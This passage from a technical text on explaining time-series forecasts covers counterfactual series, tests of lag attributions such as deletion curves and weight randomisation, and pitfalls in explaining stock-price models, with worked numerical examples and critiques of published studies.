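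Kinjo's real-data example uses 61 months of Google searches in Japan. The model predicts searches for sake from searches for Japanese cuisine and for hot pot. To raise the predicted sake searches, the method increased hot pot searches mainly in the latest month and Japanese cuisine searches more gradually. Kinjo reads this as a sign that promoting Japanese cuisine over a long period would raise sake sales, but the data include neither sales nor promotions. As he notes, sake and hot pot searches also follow a similar seasonal pattern, so a model could learn to predict one from the other even if neither affected the other.

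Such suggestions can be strange. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024) trained a network on speeds from 3,169 road segments in California. They searched for changes to the roads that would raise the predicted speed on a congested suburban segment from 30 to 56 km/h. The chosen solution raised the speed limit from 72 to about 106 km/h and added restaurants, car parks and similar places nearby, which brought the predicted speed to 54.7 km/h. For weekday afternoons, the search also removed lanes.

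The researchers explain the added restaurants by saying that quiet residential roads tend to have more such places nearby than busy through roads do, so adding them makes a road's data resemble a quiet road's. For the lanes, they suggest that a narrower entrance lets fewer cars in. But when they penalised adding places and removing lanes, the search generally came closer to the target than before. The direction of a suggested change can therefore depend on which of many solutions the search finds. Including the road features and other context data had also lowered the average error only from 6.9 to 6.5 km/h, so the model may not have estimated their effects very well.

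### Whether a counterfactual series is advice

Papers in this field often call their results actionable. The ForecastCF paper opens with an example that has 14 days of sales and a target of rising sales over the next 12 days. The counterfactual series has lower sales in the first week and higher sales in the last few days. The paper suggests that a shop could produce this pattern by raising prices in the first week and running a marketing campaign in the second. But those two weeks are already over. If the shop did this over the next two weeks instead, it would deliberately drive customers away for a week to make its sales curve steeper. The model might well forecast higher sales as a result, but there's no reason to think that customers would buy more.

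In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out that a counterfactual explanation shows which input would give the desired result, but not how to reach that input. They propose searching for the smallest action instead of the nearest input. For a time series the two can differ a lot, because an action also affects later values. Raising the forecast to 103.1 through lag 3 takes an increase of 6 if the later lags keep their values, but only about 0.9 if they respond as the three-lag equation predicts.

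Even an action that changes the model's prediction may not change the outcome. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, distinguish gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which changes the thing being predicted. Their example is a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Earning a degree makes an applicant a better programmer, whereas automatically generating activity on the code-sharing site GitHub may raise the model's prediction just as much without improving the applicant's skill. If many applicants do this, activity stops predicting skill, and the next version of the model will no longer use it. A counterfactual explanation can recommend either action, since it only requires the prediction to change. König and colleagues advise recommending only actions that change the causes of the outcome.

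Similarly, a shop that buys its own products today raises lag 1, and therefore tomorrow's sales forecast, without raising real demand. Past sales are partly an effect of demand, just as electricity load during a heatwave is partly an effect of the heat, so changing either one leaves its cause the same.

*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that if the underlying process has a trend, an action that would work today may fail by the time someone completes it. Recalculating then doesn't solve the problem, because the new action also takes time.

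Searches over future inputs that someone controls, like the valves and pumps of a vacuum system, are the most promising candidates for advice, but even these need evidence that the inputs affect the outcome. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) also changes the future instead of the past, but it forecasts from a written description of future conditions. A counterfactual series over past values is more useful for examining the model. If a rise of 1 in the latest load would have pushed the forecast over a safety limit, the operator knows that the forecast is close to triggering an alarm. Adding restaurants is poor advice for a city that wants faster traffic, but the model's developer can infer from it that the network probably treats a sign of quiet roads as a cause of them.

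## Testing whether the named lags drive the forecast

An attribution method will rank the lags of any model, including one that has learned nothing, and a wrong ranking can look as convincing as a right one. Here is a sequence of tests that can expose a wrong ranking:

1. Run the method on a linear model, for which the exact scores are known.
2. Run it on a model trained on synthetic data in which only certain lags matter.
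3. Delete the highest-ranked lags from real windows, and compare the effect with that of deleting lags in other orders.
4. Randomise the model's weights and check that the scores change.
5. Repeat the explanation for other training seeds and for neighbouring windows.

### Starting with known answers

For the three-lag model with the window 98, 101, 104 and a reference of 100, the software should give lags 1, 2 and 3 scores of +2.4, +0.3 and −0.2. If it gives these scores in reverse order, it is counting lags from the wrong end. If all three scores are wrong by the same factor, someone probably forgot to convert standardised values back to the original units. This test takes minutes, but it can't show how a method handles interactions between lags.

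Another easy test scores lags that the model can't use. *Series Saliency* (2020) explained an autoregression on the last 50 values using a window of about 300. The scores varied within the last 50 steps and were uniform over the older ones, as they should be.

For a neural network, the analyst can generate data in which only a few chosen lags affect the future, train the network, and check whether the method finds them. TempShap found the planted lags, but Zhao and colleagues had drawn the values independently at each time step, so no neighbour carried the same information as a planted lag. In an autocorrelated series, a network could learn to use lag 8 when the rule uses lag 9, and a correct attribution would then give lag 8 the high score. It therefore helps to run the test twice, first with independent values and then with realistic autocorrelation. If the scores still miss the planted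 lag, the analyst can change that lag by hand to see whether the network uses it.

When the model uses several variables, the test should plant a signal in a known variable at a known time, because Ismail and colleagues found that many methods identify only the time correctly.

Most tests with known answers are for classifiers. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), for example, includes time series but only classification models. *TimeSAE* (2026) also explains the forecasters Chronos and TimeGPT. Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark for forecasting, with windows of 96 values, horizons of 24 steps and four channels. Each channel has its own level, scale and daily cycle. A coin flip determines whether a channel also contains a pattern, at known positions, that changes its future. An explanation scores well if it highlights those positions,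 so the test doesn't have to delete any values. However, the data follow the same structure as the researchers' own model, IB-Forecast, which gives that model an advantage over the others.

Analysts can also build in a failure deliberately and see whether their tests detect it. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, trained some models on shuffled promotion and display records so they couldn't learn those effects. In one such model's explanation, promotions had only 0.14 times their true effect and prices had 1.35 times theirs. The model's total effects still agreed fairly well with those of another forecaster, and only comparing each input separately revealed the problem. The same approach works for lags. If analysts shuffle lag 7 during training, its score should be close to zero.

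### Deletion curves

A deletion test works on the real model and real data. It replaces lags one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the forecast each time. If the ranking is right, the forecast should change quickly. In the running example, with a reference of 100, the forecasts are:

| Lags deleted | Highest score first (lags 1, 2, 3) | Lowest score first (lags 3, 2, 1) | Average over all six orders |
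|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102.5 | 102.5 | 102.5 |
| 1 | 100.1 | 102.7 | 101.67 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 102.4 | 100.83 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average fall | 2.53 | 0.80 | 1.67 |

The last row averages the fall from 102.5 over the three deletions:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f_h(x) - f_h(x \text{ without the top } k \text{ lags})\big].$$

Deleting lags in the attribution's order scores 2.53, which beats the 1.67 for a random order. But deleting the latest lags first gives the same order as the attribution, so it gets the same score. The test therefore can't show that the attribution adds anything to the rule of thumb that recent lags matter most. This rule often does well on autocorrelated series, so every deletion test should include a latest-first order as well as a random one. For a seasonal series, it also makes sense to try an order that starts with the same hour yesterday or the same month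 last year.

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, compared deleting and restoring inputs in order of importance with doing so in random order. The model forecast 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90, and the test covered 30 randomly chosen series. Deleting inputs by importance changed the forecasts faster than random deletion did, with an average gap of 0.217 between the curves. Restoring them by importance also recovered the forecasts faster, with a gap of 0.271. The gaps stayed similar when Kechyn drew the background data with five different seeds.

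Individual series varied much more. The standard deviation of the restoration gap was 0.44, so if the gaps were normally distributed, the ranking would do worse than a random order on about a quarter of the series. A good average is therefore weak support for the explanation of any one forecast. Kechyn also didn't compare the ranking with an order that starts with the latest days, and recent days may well matter most in grocery sales. The test appears to have used a standard SHAP ranking of single inputs, so it provides little evidence about the paper's own method, which scores groups.

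### The first scores for forecasting, and what later work changed

In *Evaluation of interpretability methods for multivariate time series forecasting*, Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2021) adapted the average fall in the table from classification and called it the area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR). They replaced the ten highest-ranked inputs with random values from the data and averaged the results over many draws and all forecast steps. They tested inputs that raise the forecast separately from those that lower it.

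Their other score, the ablation percentage threshold (APT), is the share of inputs one must delete before the forecast moves by 10%. A lower share is better. This score depends heavily on the level of the series. In the running example, a 10% move is 10.25, but deleting all three lags moves the forecast by only 2.5, so every ranking gets the worst score, 100%. With a threshold of 2%, deleting lag 1 is enough.

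Ozyegen and colleagues compared SHAP, single replacement and a random ranking on three kinds of model and four datasets: household electricity use, sales at two retail chains, and blood glucose. SHAP had the highest AOPCR in 19 of 24 comparisons. Single replacement with the long-run mean scored highest in the other five, and it always beat single replacement with the mean of the current window. In the test of inputs that raise the forecast, moving an LSTM's electricity forecast by 10% required deleting 60% of the inputs in random order, but only 0.8% in SHAP's order. The random ranking was easy to beat because its AOPCR was close to zero throughout, probably as a result of its rises and falls cancelling out.

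The researchers also retrained a tree-based model on only the ten inputs that SHAP ranked highest. Its error on the electricity data rose slightly, from 0.0426 to 0.0449. On the glucose data, ten inputs chosen by any of four methods did almost as well as the full set. The chosen inputs therefore carry enough information for a new model to forecast nearly as well, but the original model may have relied on others, especially if neighbouring lags are near-copies.

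Later tests fixed some of these weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues take the change from deleting the top-ranked inputs and subtract the change from keeping only those inputs, after dividing each by the change from deleting everything. In the running example with one lag selected, lag 1 scores 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 and lag 2 scores 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76.

They also made three corrections to keep the comparison fair:

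- Every method selects the same number of inputs. Otherwise a method could select the whole window and get a perfect score.
- The window's average and spread stay at their original values. Many networks rescale each window by its own average, so deleting one lag would otherwise change how the network sees all the others.
- A deleted value becomes the usual seasonal value or the window's mean, so the altered window stays plausible.

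Even with this score, a correct attribution can do poorly. Suppose ten lags contribute equally to a forecast and a perfect attribution selects two of them. Deleting those two removes 20% of the total effect, while keeping only those two removes 80%, so the score is −0.6. This helps explain why DLinear's exact attributions did poorly on one of the datasets.

Choosing a good control can matter more than refining the score. For example, Li and colleagues reported high pass rates for NVExplain but did not compare it with a ranking that puts the most recent lags first, which NVExplain's formula may closely resemble.

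### Two deletion experiments with opposite verdicts

Zhao and colleagues ran the most revealing test of this kind. They ranked inputs with TempShap and with several other methods, deleted them in ten equal steps, and measured how quickly the forecasts lost accuracy. If $E_j$ is the squared error after step $j$, and $E_{\text{all}}$ is the error with everything deleted, the score is

$$U_j = \frac{E_{\text{all}} - E_j}{E_{\text{all}} - E_0}, \qquad S = \sum_{j} 0.8^{\,j-1}\,(U_{j-1} - U_j).$$

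$U$ is 1 for the full window and 0 when nothing is left. $S$ rewards rankings that cause an early loss of accuracy.

If the real outcome in the running example is 104.5, deleting lags 1, 2 and 3 in that order changes the squared error from 4 to 19.36, then 22.09, then 20.25. $U$ goes from 1 to 0.05, then −0.11, then 0. It falls below zero after two deletions because only lag 3 is left, and lag 3 alone gives a worse forecast than no lags. $S$ is 1.01 for this order and 0.63 for the opposite order.

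TempShap's signed scores suit this measure well because deleting inputs from the most positive score to the most negative removes the helpful inputs first and leaves the harmful ones to degrade the forecast.

The researchers used three datasets, three models and three training seeds, for a total of 27 runs. In the main experiment, they replaced deleted values with the training mean. In the other experiment, they kept the same rankings but estimated each deleted value from the remaining ones, assuming that the values in a window are jointly normal.

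| Ranking | Median $S$, mean replacement | Runs won against PAX-TS | Median $S$, filled in from the rest | Runs won against PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap, signed | 0.931 | 24 of 27 | 0.097 | 3 of 27 |
| TempShap, ignoring signs | 0.901 | 16 of 27 | 0.269 | 17 of 27 |
| Removing one value at a time | 0.892 | 10 of 27 | 0.216 | 11 of 27 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | – | 0.212 | – |

The signed ranking went from winning 24 runs against PAX-TS to winning only 3, although neither the models nor the rankings had changed. Zhao and colleagues leave the explanation as an open problem, but a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose a model predicts

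$$2 \times \text{lag 1} - \text{lag 2} + 0.5 \times (\text{lag 24} - 100).$$

All three lags are at 104, and each has a mean of 100. Lags 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, while lag 24 is unrelated to both. The forecast is 106.

| Deleted lag | Forecast with the mean in its place | Forecast with an estimate from the other lags |
|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | 98 | 105.2 |
| Lag 24 | 104 | 104 |

Replacing lag 1 with the mean changes the forecast four times as much as replacing lag 24 with the mean. The forecast drops below 100, its value with all three lags deleted, because lag 2 still pulls it down and lag 1 no longer compensates. If lag 1 is instead estimated from the other lags, lag 2 gives an estimate of 103.6, and the forecast barely changes. Removing lag 24 then has a larger effect, because no other lag can replace it. The ranking that scores better therefore starts with lag 1 when removed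 values are set to the mean, but with lag 24 when they are estimated from the other lags.

Mean replacement measures how the model reacts when one value becomes typical and the others stay unchanged. If the value is instead filled in from the other lags, the test measures how much the forecast depends on information those lags can't supply. The earlier choice between being true to the model and being true to the data therefore affects the test as much as the attribution. TempShap calculates its scores with mean replacement, so the first experiment tests TempShap on the same kind of altered window that produced its ranking.

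In the second experiment, the estimates for the electricity-transformer data (ETTh1) were worse than using the mean in 22 of 72 checks, so the test often failed to provide plausible values there. The other two datasets had no such failures, but the signed ranking still did poorly on them. It won only three runs against PAX-TS in total, so it must have lost at least 15 of the 18 runs there, and it beat removing one value at a time in only 5 of those 18.

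If accuracy never rose above its starting point, the lowest possible $S$ over ten steps would be 0.8⁹, or about 0.134, but the signed ranking's median is 0.097. So in at least half of the runs, replacing some of the top-ranked values with estimates made the forecasts more accurate than they were with the real values. The estimates may have smoothed out noise that the models had learned to follow.

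The first result also needs caution. On ETTh1 with the LSTM, the methods nearly tied under mean replacement (0.93 for TempShap and 0.91 for PAX-TS), while the gap was much larger for DLinear on weather data (1.95 and 0.81). The 27 runs include three seeds for each pairing of a model with a dataset, so they provide less evidence than 27 separate cases would. Zhao and colleagues calculated each ranking from 24 windows and tested it on 24 others. This is a fair test of which inputs a model usually needs, but it doesn't test the ranking for any single forecast.

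A similar reversal occurs with classifiers. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each method's scores matched the model's response when parts of the series were removed. On synthetic data, the paper's own method fell from 0.872 to −0.184 when the gaps were filled with a simpler replacement instead of realistic generated values, while integrated gradients rose from −0.288 to 0.568. The paper claims that its method still wins on real data with the simpler replacement, but its results for heart recordings contradict this, with its method scoring 0.374 and a version of WindowSHAP scoring 0.517.

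*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* sets the sensible standard that replacing relevant values should change the output a lot and replacing irrelevant ones should hardly change it. But on real data nobody knows in advance which values are relevant, so testing either the replacement or the attribution depends on the other. Mean replacement or another fixed reference tests more directly which lags drove a forecast, as long as the altered windows are plausible. A ranking that also does well when the removed values are estimated from the remaining ones deserves more confidence. If the two tests give conflicting results, the analyst should report both.

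### Randomising the model's weights

If the scores describe what a model has learned, they should change when random numbers replace its weights. The usual test randomizes the weights layer by layer, from output to input, and compares the scores with the originals after each step. A related test trains the model on mismatched windows and outcomes. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient.

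For forecasts, the result can be hard to interpret because attributions also depend on the input. In the running example, lag 1 is 4 away from the reference of 100, while lags 2 and 3 are 1 and 2 away. If we draw all three weights at random between 0 and 1, lag 1 still gets the highest absolute score 73% of the time because it is furthest from the reference. A check of the top-ranked lag would therefore usually find no change, even though the formula is exact.

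*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, compares the trained model's scores with those of five randomised models, the randomised models' scores with each other, and both kinds of scores with the input itself. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained model's scores from integrated gradients were always less similar to the randomised models' scores than those were to each other, which suggests that training had changed the scores. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran similar checks on the weather model Aurora, for three regions and five random seeds, and found that its maps depended on what the model had learned. It also warns that passing these checks doesn't make an explanation scientifically valid.

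The check can even reject good explanations. When Iyer randomised the output layer that calculates the effects of promotions, the new effects had rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.82 with the originals. Some correct models failed the 0.5 threshold and some deliberately broken ones passed. With every layer randomised, the correlations were still 0.44 to 0.70, because the model's design allows an effect only in weeks with something planned and makes it larger for items that sell more. Iyer stopped using the check as evidence. It seems most useful for catching a method whose scores hardly change, and only after a comparison with the input.

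### Repeating over seeds and neighbouring windows

Repeating the analysis with a new random seed can mean explaining the same model again or retraining it, and the two test different things. If the ranking of the lags changes when the analyst explains the same model again, the calculation needs more samples.

If the ranking of lags changes when the analyst retrains the model, each explanation may still be right about its own network, because two networks can forecast equally well while one relies on lag 1 and the other on lag 2. The analyst can check this by setting lag 1 to its reference value in both networks. If their forecasts respond differently, the networks use lag 1 differently, and it's safer to report the lags as a block.

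Agreement between seeds doesn't prove much either, because models trained on the same data can share the same bias. In one of Iyer's simulations, shops planned promotions for weeks when demand was already high. Models trained with three different seeds passed the agreement check, but all overstated the effect of the plans, by factors of 1.33 to 1.40. LightGBM, a quite different kind of model, overstated it by a factor of 1.26. The explanations correctly described how the forecasts responded to the plans, but part of that response reflected demand that would have been there anyway.

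Neighbouring windows share nearly all their values, so large differences between their explanations need a reason. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) found that scores were often inconsistent across overlapping windows. Some change is correct, however, because an observation's effect can depend on its lag. When the running example moves forward one step, the observation of 104 goes from lag 1 to lag 2 and its score falls from 2.4 to 1.2. For a nonlinear model, the analyst can replace the same observation in both windows and compare how the forecasts change. If they change by similar amounts but the scores differ greatly, the attribution method is probably unstable.

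### Patterns that have no place in time

A model may respond to a trend or a cycle instead of to values at particular times. A list of lag scores can then be correct and still mislead. Take a model that measures the average rise per step,

$$0.5 \times (\text{lag 1} - \text{lag 3}).$$

For the window 98, 101, 104, the output is 3. With a flat reference window at any level, the reference output is 0, so the scores always add up to 3. But the split between the lags depends entirely on the level:

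| Reference for every lag | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 104 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The model responds to the difference between the latest value and the oldest. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the latest value matters, and one who saw only the last row would conclude that the oldest does.

A cycle can also make the attributions change at every step even though the model keeps detecting the same pattern. Suppose a model measures the strength of a four-step cycle as (lag 1 − lag 3)² + (lag 2 − lag 4)². For the window −10, 0, 10, 0, oldest first, the output is 400. With a reference of zero, lags 2 and 4 each have a Shapley value of 200 and the other two score zero. One step later the window is 0, 10, 0, −10. The output is still 400, but now lags 1 and 3 each score 200 and the other two score zero. Averaging over many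 windows gives all four lags the same score.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi reported this failure in 2023 for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME. They tested classifiers on simulated series in which the informative pattern was either a region in time or a hidden property such as frequency, but the arithmetic above applies to forecasters too. Better attributions for single lags don't solve the problem, because frequency is a property of several lags together.

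An analyst can fix this by splitting the window into a level, a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder, and treating each component as one input. They can then replace one component at a time and record the change in the forecast. In the first example, removing the trend lowers the output from 3 to 0 whatever the level. To test whether a method has this problem, the analyst can add a cycle to synthetic data, shift its starting point, and check whether the highest scores move while the forecast's dependence on the cycle stays the same.

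### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Scores for a linear model differ from weight × distance from the reference | A mistake in the lag numbering, the scaling or the reference value |
| Lags that the model can't read get clearly different scores | The method is picking up patterns in the data or its own noise |
| The scores miss a planted lag although the forecasts are accurate | The method has failed, or the model uses a correlated neighbour |
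| The ranking beats a random order but not a latest-first order | The scores may add nothing to the rule that recent lags matter most |
| Deleting the top lags changes the forecast a lot, but keeping only those lags doesn't preserve it | The forecast also needs other lags, or the lags interact |
| Deleting some lags does more damage than deleting all of them | The remaining lags mislead the model without the values that normally offset them |
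| The ranking wins with mean replacement and loses when gaps are filled in from the rest | Other lags can stand in for the top-ranked ones, or one kind of replacement is unrealistic |
| Scores barely change after the weights are randomised | The scores mostly reflect the input or the model's fixed design |
| The ranking changes when the same model is explained again | The calculation used too few samples |
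| The ranking changes after retraining, with equally good forecasts | The model can use several lags interchangeably, so a block is a better unit |
| The highest scores move with every new window while the forecast hardly changes | The model may be responding to a cycle or a trend |
| Every check passes, but the model's response differs from the measured effect of a real change | The explanation is right about the model, and the model is wrong about the world |

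## What lag attributions can and cannot show about stock prices

An attribution can pass all of these tests even if the model's forecasts are no better than guesses, because the tests check the scores against the model, not the market. This is common with share prices. An analyst should therefore check whether the forecasts are better than guesses before scoring any lags.

### Checking the forecasts first

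To start, it is enough to check whether the model has a smaller error than the persistence forecast, which repeats the latest price, and whether it predicts the direction of the next move more often than chance would.

A high accuracy figure can't replace either check. Ahmad, Hadiyanto and Sanjaya (2026), in *An Explainable Hybrid Long Short-Term Memory and Extreme Gradient Boosting Framework*, forecast the next closing price of one Indonesian share from the previous 30 days of prices and trading volumes. Their model combines an LSTM, a transformer-style encoder and XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees. The abstract reports an R² of 0.94 but a directional accuracy of about 0.49. Over roughly 480 test days, random guessing would score 0.50 on average, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so 0.49 is consistent with guessing.

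The two figures are compatible because of what R² measures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the prices}}.$$

Prices vary so much over two years that almost any forecast near the latest price looks good. In a random walk, each day's change is independent of everything before it. If a price follows a random walk for $n$ days, its variance is on average about $n/6$ times the variance of a single day's change. The persistence forecast is off by exactly one day's change, so its R² is roughly $1 - 6/n$, or 0.99 for 480 days. It exceeds 0.94 in about 19 of 20 random walks of that length, so an R² of 0.94 would be a poor result even for a series that nobody can predict.

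The paper has no persistence benchmark, and its tables don't contain the 0.94. The highest R² in them is 0.78, for a version without the encoder, and the LSTM alone scores −3.15. The typical error of the 0.78 version is 413 rupiah, while the standard deviation of the test prices works out at about 875. A persistence forecast would have an error that large only if the price moved by almost half that standard deviation on a typical day. Ahmad and colleagues conclude from SHAP that price-based indicators dominate the short-term predictions. That may describe the model correctly, but it isn't evidence about what moves the share price.

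In the master's thesis *LSTM-Based Stock Index Forecasting*, Salonen (2026) ran both checks. The LSTM used 20 days of the Helsinki index OMXH25 and five economic series, such as the unemployment rate, to predict the next day's close. The test years were 2022 to 2024.

| | LSTM | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (RMSE), index points | 97.5 | 49.3 |
| Average percentage error | 1.57 | 0.78 |
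| Correlation with the real index | 0.945 | 0.985 |

The LSTM's error was twice that of persistence, and a trading rule based on its forecasts got the direction right 49.5% of the time before trading costs. If the predicted moves had nothing to do with the real ones, their squares simply add to the squared error, so the typical predicted move was

$$\sqrt{97.5^2 - 49.3^2} \approx 84 \text{ points},$$

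in a market that typically moved by 49. An attribution can show which inputs led the LSTM to predict a rise of 84 points on a given day. It can't show why the index rose, because the predictions contained no usable information about that. The networks that ForecastCF explained on S&P 500 shares probably had the same problem.

The fair baseline for a model's directional accuracy is how often the more common direction occurs, which isn't always 50%. If a share rises on 53% of days, a model that always predicts a rise is right 53% of the time.

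### Why the latest price comes first

In a model of price levels, lag 1 will nearly always get the highest score, whether or not the market has any pattern to find. The forecast has to stay near the current price, so the weights must add up to about 1. On a random walk, moving a share $w$ of the weight from lag 1 to lag 2 adds $w$ times the latest change to the error. If a day's change has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error becomes

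$$\sigma^2\,(1 + w^2),$$

which is smallest when $w$ is zero. Training therefore pushes the weight towards the latest price.

Salonen's results follow this pattern. The importance of the lags rose steadily towards the latest day, and the closing price had an average absolute SHAP value 62 times that of the second-ranked input, the unemployment rate. Salonen interprets this as the LSTM learning short-term autoregressive patterns. But the index's daily changes showed no significant autocorrelation when Salonen tested them to choose a benchmark, so the scores mostly describe how the network tracks the index's level. The comparison with unemployment is also uneven, because the network relies on the closing price for the whole level of the index and can use an economic series only to adjust it.

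In *Designing an LSTM-Based Model for Financial Asset Forecasting Using Machine Learning*, Yachou, Abahman and Hakimi (2026) report a similar ranking of lags for Apple shares and draw stronger conclusions from it. They trained a three-layer LSTM on closing prices from 2010 to 2025, with a 60-day window, and then adapted the Apple model to Microsoft. In the SHAP analysis, lags 1 to 10 had the most influence on the Apple forecasts. The scores fell sharply after the first five lags and were small beyond lag 15. For Microsoft, they declined slightly more slowly.

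The LSTM's reported R² is 0.95 and its average error is 3.03%, again without a persistence benchmark. The average percentage error of persistence is the average daily move, and Apple shares usually move by less than 3% a day. The LSTM beat an ARIMA model, a standard linear forecaster, which had an error of 5.70%. But an ARIMA model that receives each new price should be about as accurate as persistence, as Salonen's was, with an error of 0.782% against 0.780%. The ARIMA model for Apple was therefore probably forecasting many days ahead without new data, which makes it easy to beat.

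Yachou and colleagues also report that 68% of the predicted directions were right, which would be extraordinary. But they give a Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility) of 1.23. Trading daily on predictions that accurate would give an annual ratio of about 4 or more, unless the wrong predictions fell on the days with the largest moves. The paper also gives two different figures for the typical error, $3.17 in the abstract and $7.03 in the tables. The evidence that this model can predict Apple's stock price is weak, and so is the case for treating its lag scores as facts about that price.

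The paper interprets the positive slope between lag 1 and the forecast as a stable momentum effect. Momentum means that rises tend to be followed by further rises. A positive slope in price levels doesn't show this, because the persistence forecast has a slope of 1 on lag 1 and predicts no change in price.

### The same forecast in levels and in changes

The running example has a positive weight on lag 1 and predicts the opposite of momentum. Subtracting the latest price from the forecast gives the predicted change:

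$$-0.4 \times \text{lag 1} + 0.3 \times \text{lag 2} + 0.1 \times \text{lag 3}$$

$$= -0.4\,(\text{lag 1} - \text{lag 2}) - 0.1\,(\text{lag 2} - \text{lag 3}).$$

In the window 98, 101, 104, both changes are +3. The latest rise contributes −1.2 to the predicted change and the earlier rise contributes −0.3. They total −1.5, so the predicted price is 102.5, down from 104. The model predicts that two fifths of the latest rise and a tenth of the earlier one will reverse.

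Expressed in price levels, with a reference of 100, lag 1 raises the forecast by 2.4. Expressed in price changes, with a reference of no change, the latest rise lowers the forecast by 1.2. Both statements are correct because the first compares the forecast with 100 and the second compares it with 104. A trader who saw only the +2.4 might think the model predicts a rise, when it predicts a fall.

Subtracting the scores of the persistence forecast shows how the two fit together.

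| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the three-lag forecast | +2.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Scores for the persistence forecast | +4.0 | 0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Difference, which explains the predicted change | −1.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −1.5 |

The bottom row is more useful than the top one, but its split of the −1.5 still depends on the reference. Changing the reference from 100 to 98 would make the scores −2.4, +0.9 and 0. Using price changes as the inputs removes this problem, because "no change" is an obvious reference and the scores of −1.2 and −0.3 are the same at any price level.

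For a neural network trained on prices, an analyst can get such scores without retraining:

1. Describe the window by its latest price and the changes leading up to it.
2. Keep the latest price fixed. To remove a change, set it to zero and rebuild the older prices.
3. Run the network and subtract the latest price from its forecast.
4. Use these results in single replacement or Shapley values as usual.

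Removing the latest rise from the example turns the window into 101, 104, 104. The forecast is then 103.7, 1.2 higher than before, as it should be. Removing all the changes leaves a flat window. If the network still predicts a move, that move can't be attributed to any of the changes and must be listed separately in the explanation.

Using price changes instead of price levels also avoids windows that combine prices from different decades. Wildi and Hadji Misheva (2022), in *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets*, object that filling gaps with randomly chosen data can mix unrelated price levels and bursts of volatility. Setting a change to zero can't create a jump in the price level, although a flat stretch during a crash is still unrealistic.

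### Lags that can replace each other

Neighbouring prices are so similar that different ways of weighting them fit the training data almost equally well. The table lists five models, with their errors on a random walk and their predictions for the window 98, 101, 104.

| Weights on lags 1, 2 and 3 | Typical error compared with persistence | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | equal | 0 |
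| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.5% higher | −0.3 |
| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 1.0% higher | −0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 2.0% higher | −0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 8.2% higher | −1.5 |

The third and fourth models make the same prediction here, but it comes from lag 3 in one and lag 2 in the other. Comparing accuracy is a very slow way to choose between such models. For example, the expected gap in squared error between the second model and persistence would take about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, to reach twice its standard error. Equally good models can therefore have different second-ranked lags.

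An early study, *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (Freeborough and van Zyl, 2022), found this kind of disagreement between networks trained on daily S&P 500 data from 1984 to 2021. Freeborough's thesis of the same year, *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data*, gives the details. A plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) each used 92 days of opening, closing, adjusted closing, high and low prices and trading volume to predict the close seven days ahead. Their percentage errors were almost the same, at 1.83, 1.81 and 1.81.

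Freeborough explained the three networks with single replacement, integrated gradients, added noise and shuffling. The last three days mattered most in all of them, but the networks differed in their use of older days. The LSTM made little use of anything before day 78 of the window. The GRU used information from much further back, and the plain network's scores alternated between high and low from day to day. Freeborough attributes the differences to how each type of network handles memory. That may be right, but with one trained network of each type, some of the differences could come from the random starting weights. Freeborough also didn't include a persistence benchmark, so we can't tell whether any of these patterns improved the forecasts.

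It is easy to read a market explanation into an attribution score. The GRU gave extra weight to the first three days of its window, more likely because of how the network starts up from an empty memory than because of the financial calendar. The thesis suggests that the market's strength at the start of a financial quarter is a useful indicator, but the window slides forward one day at a time, so its first day can be any day of the quarter. The window also covers 92 trading days, which is more than four months, while a quarter is three.

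The shuffling test gives an even clearer example of interchangeable inputs. An index pays no dividends and has no share splits, so its closing price and adjusted closing price should be identical. Yet for the plain recurrent network, the test assigned 19.8% of the importance to one and 24.1% to the other. Nothing about the market can explain this difference, because the two inputs contain the same numbers.

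Wildi and Hadji Misheva measured how much comes from the random start alone. They trained the same network 100 times to predict the next daily return of Bitcoin from the last six, changing only the initial weights, and calculated the slope of the forecast for every lag on every day. The slopes differed a good deal between runs. On average, though, the 100 networks were close to

$$\text{predicted return} = 0.0015 + 0.065 \times (\text{sum of the last six returns}).$$

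So a network with 801 parameters amounted, on average, to an equally weighted moving average. No lag was the most influential overall, and an analyst who explained a single run would have reported a most influential lag that depended on the run's random start. Averaging the scores over many runs removes this dependence, but the result describes the group of networks rather than the one in use. Wildi and Hadji Misheva describe the gain in forecast accuracy as "rather underwhelming".

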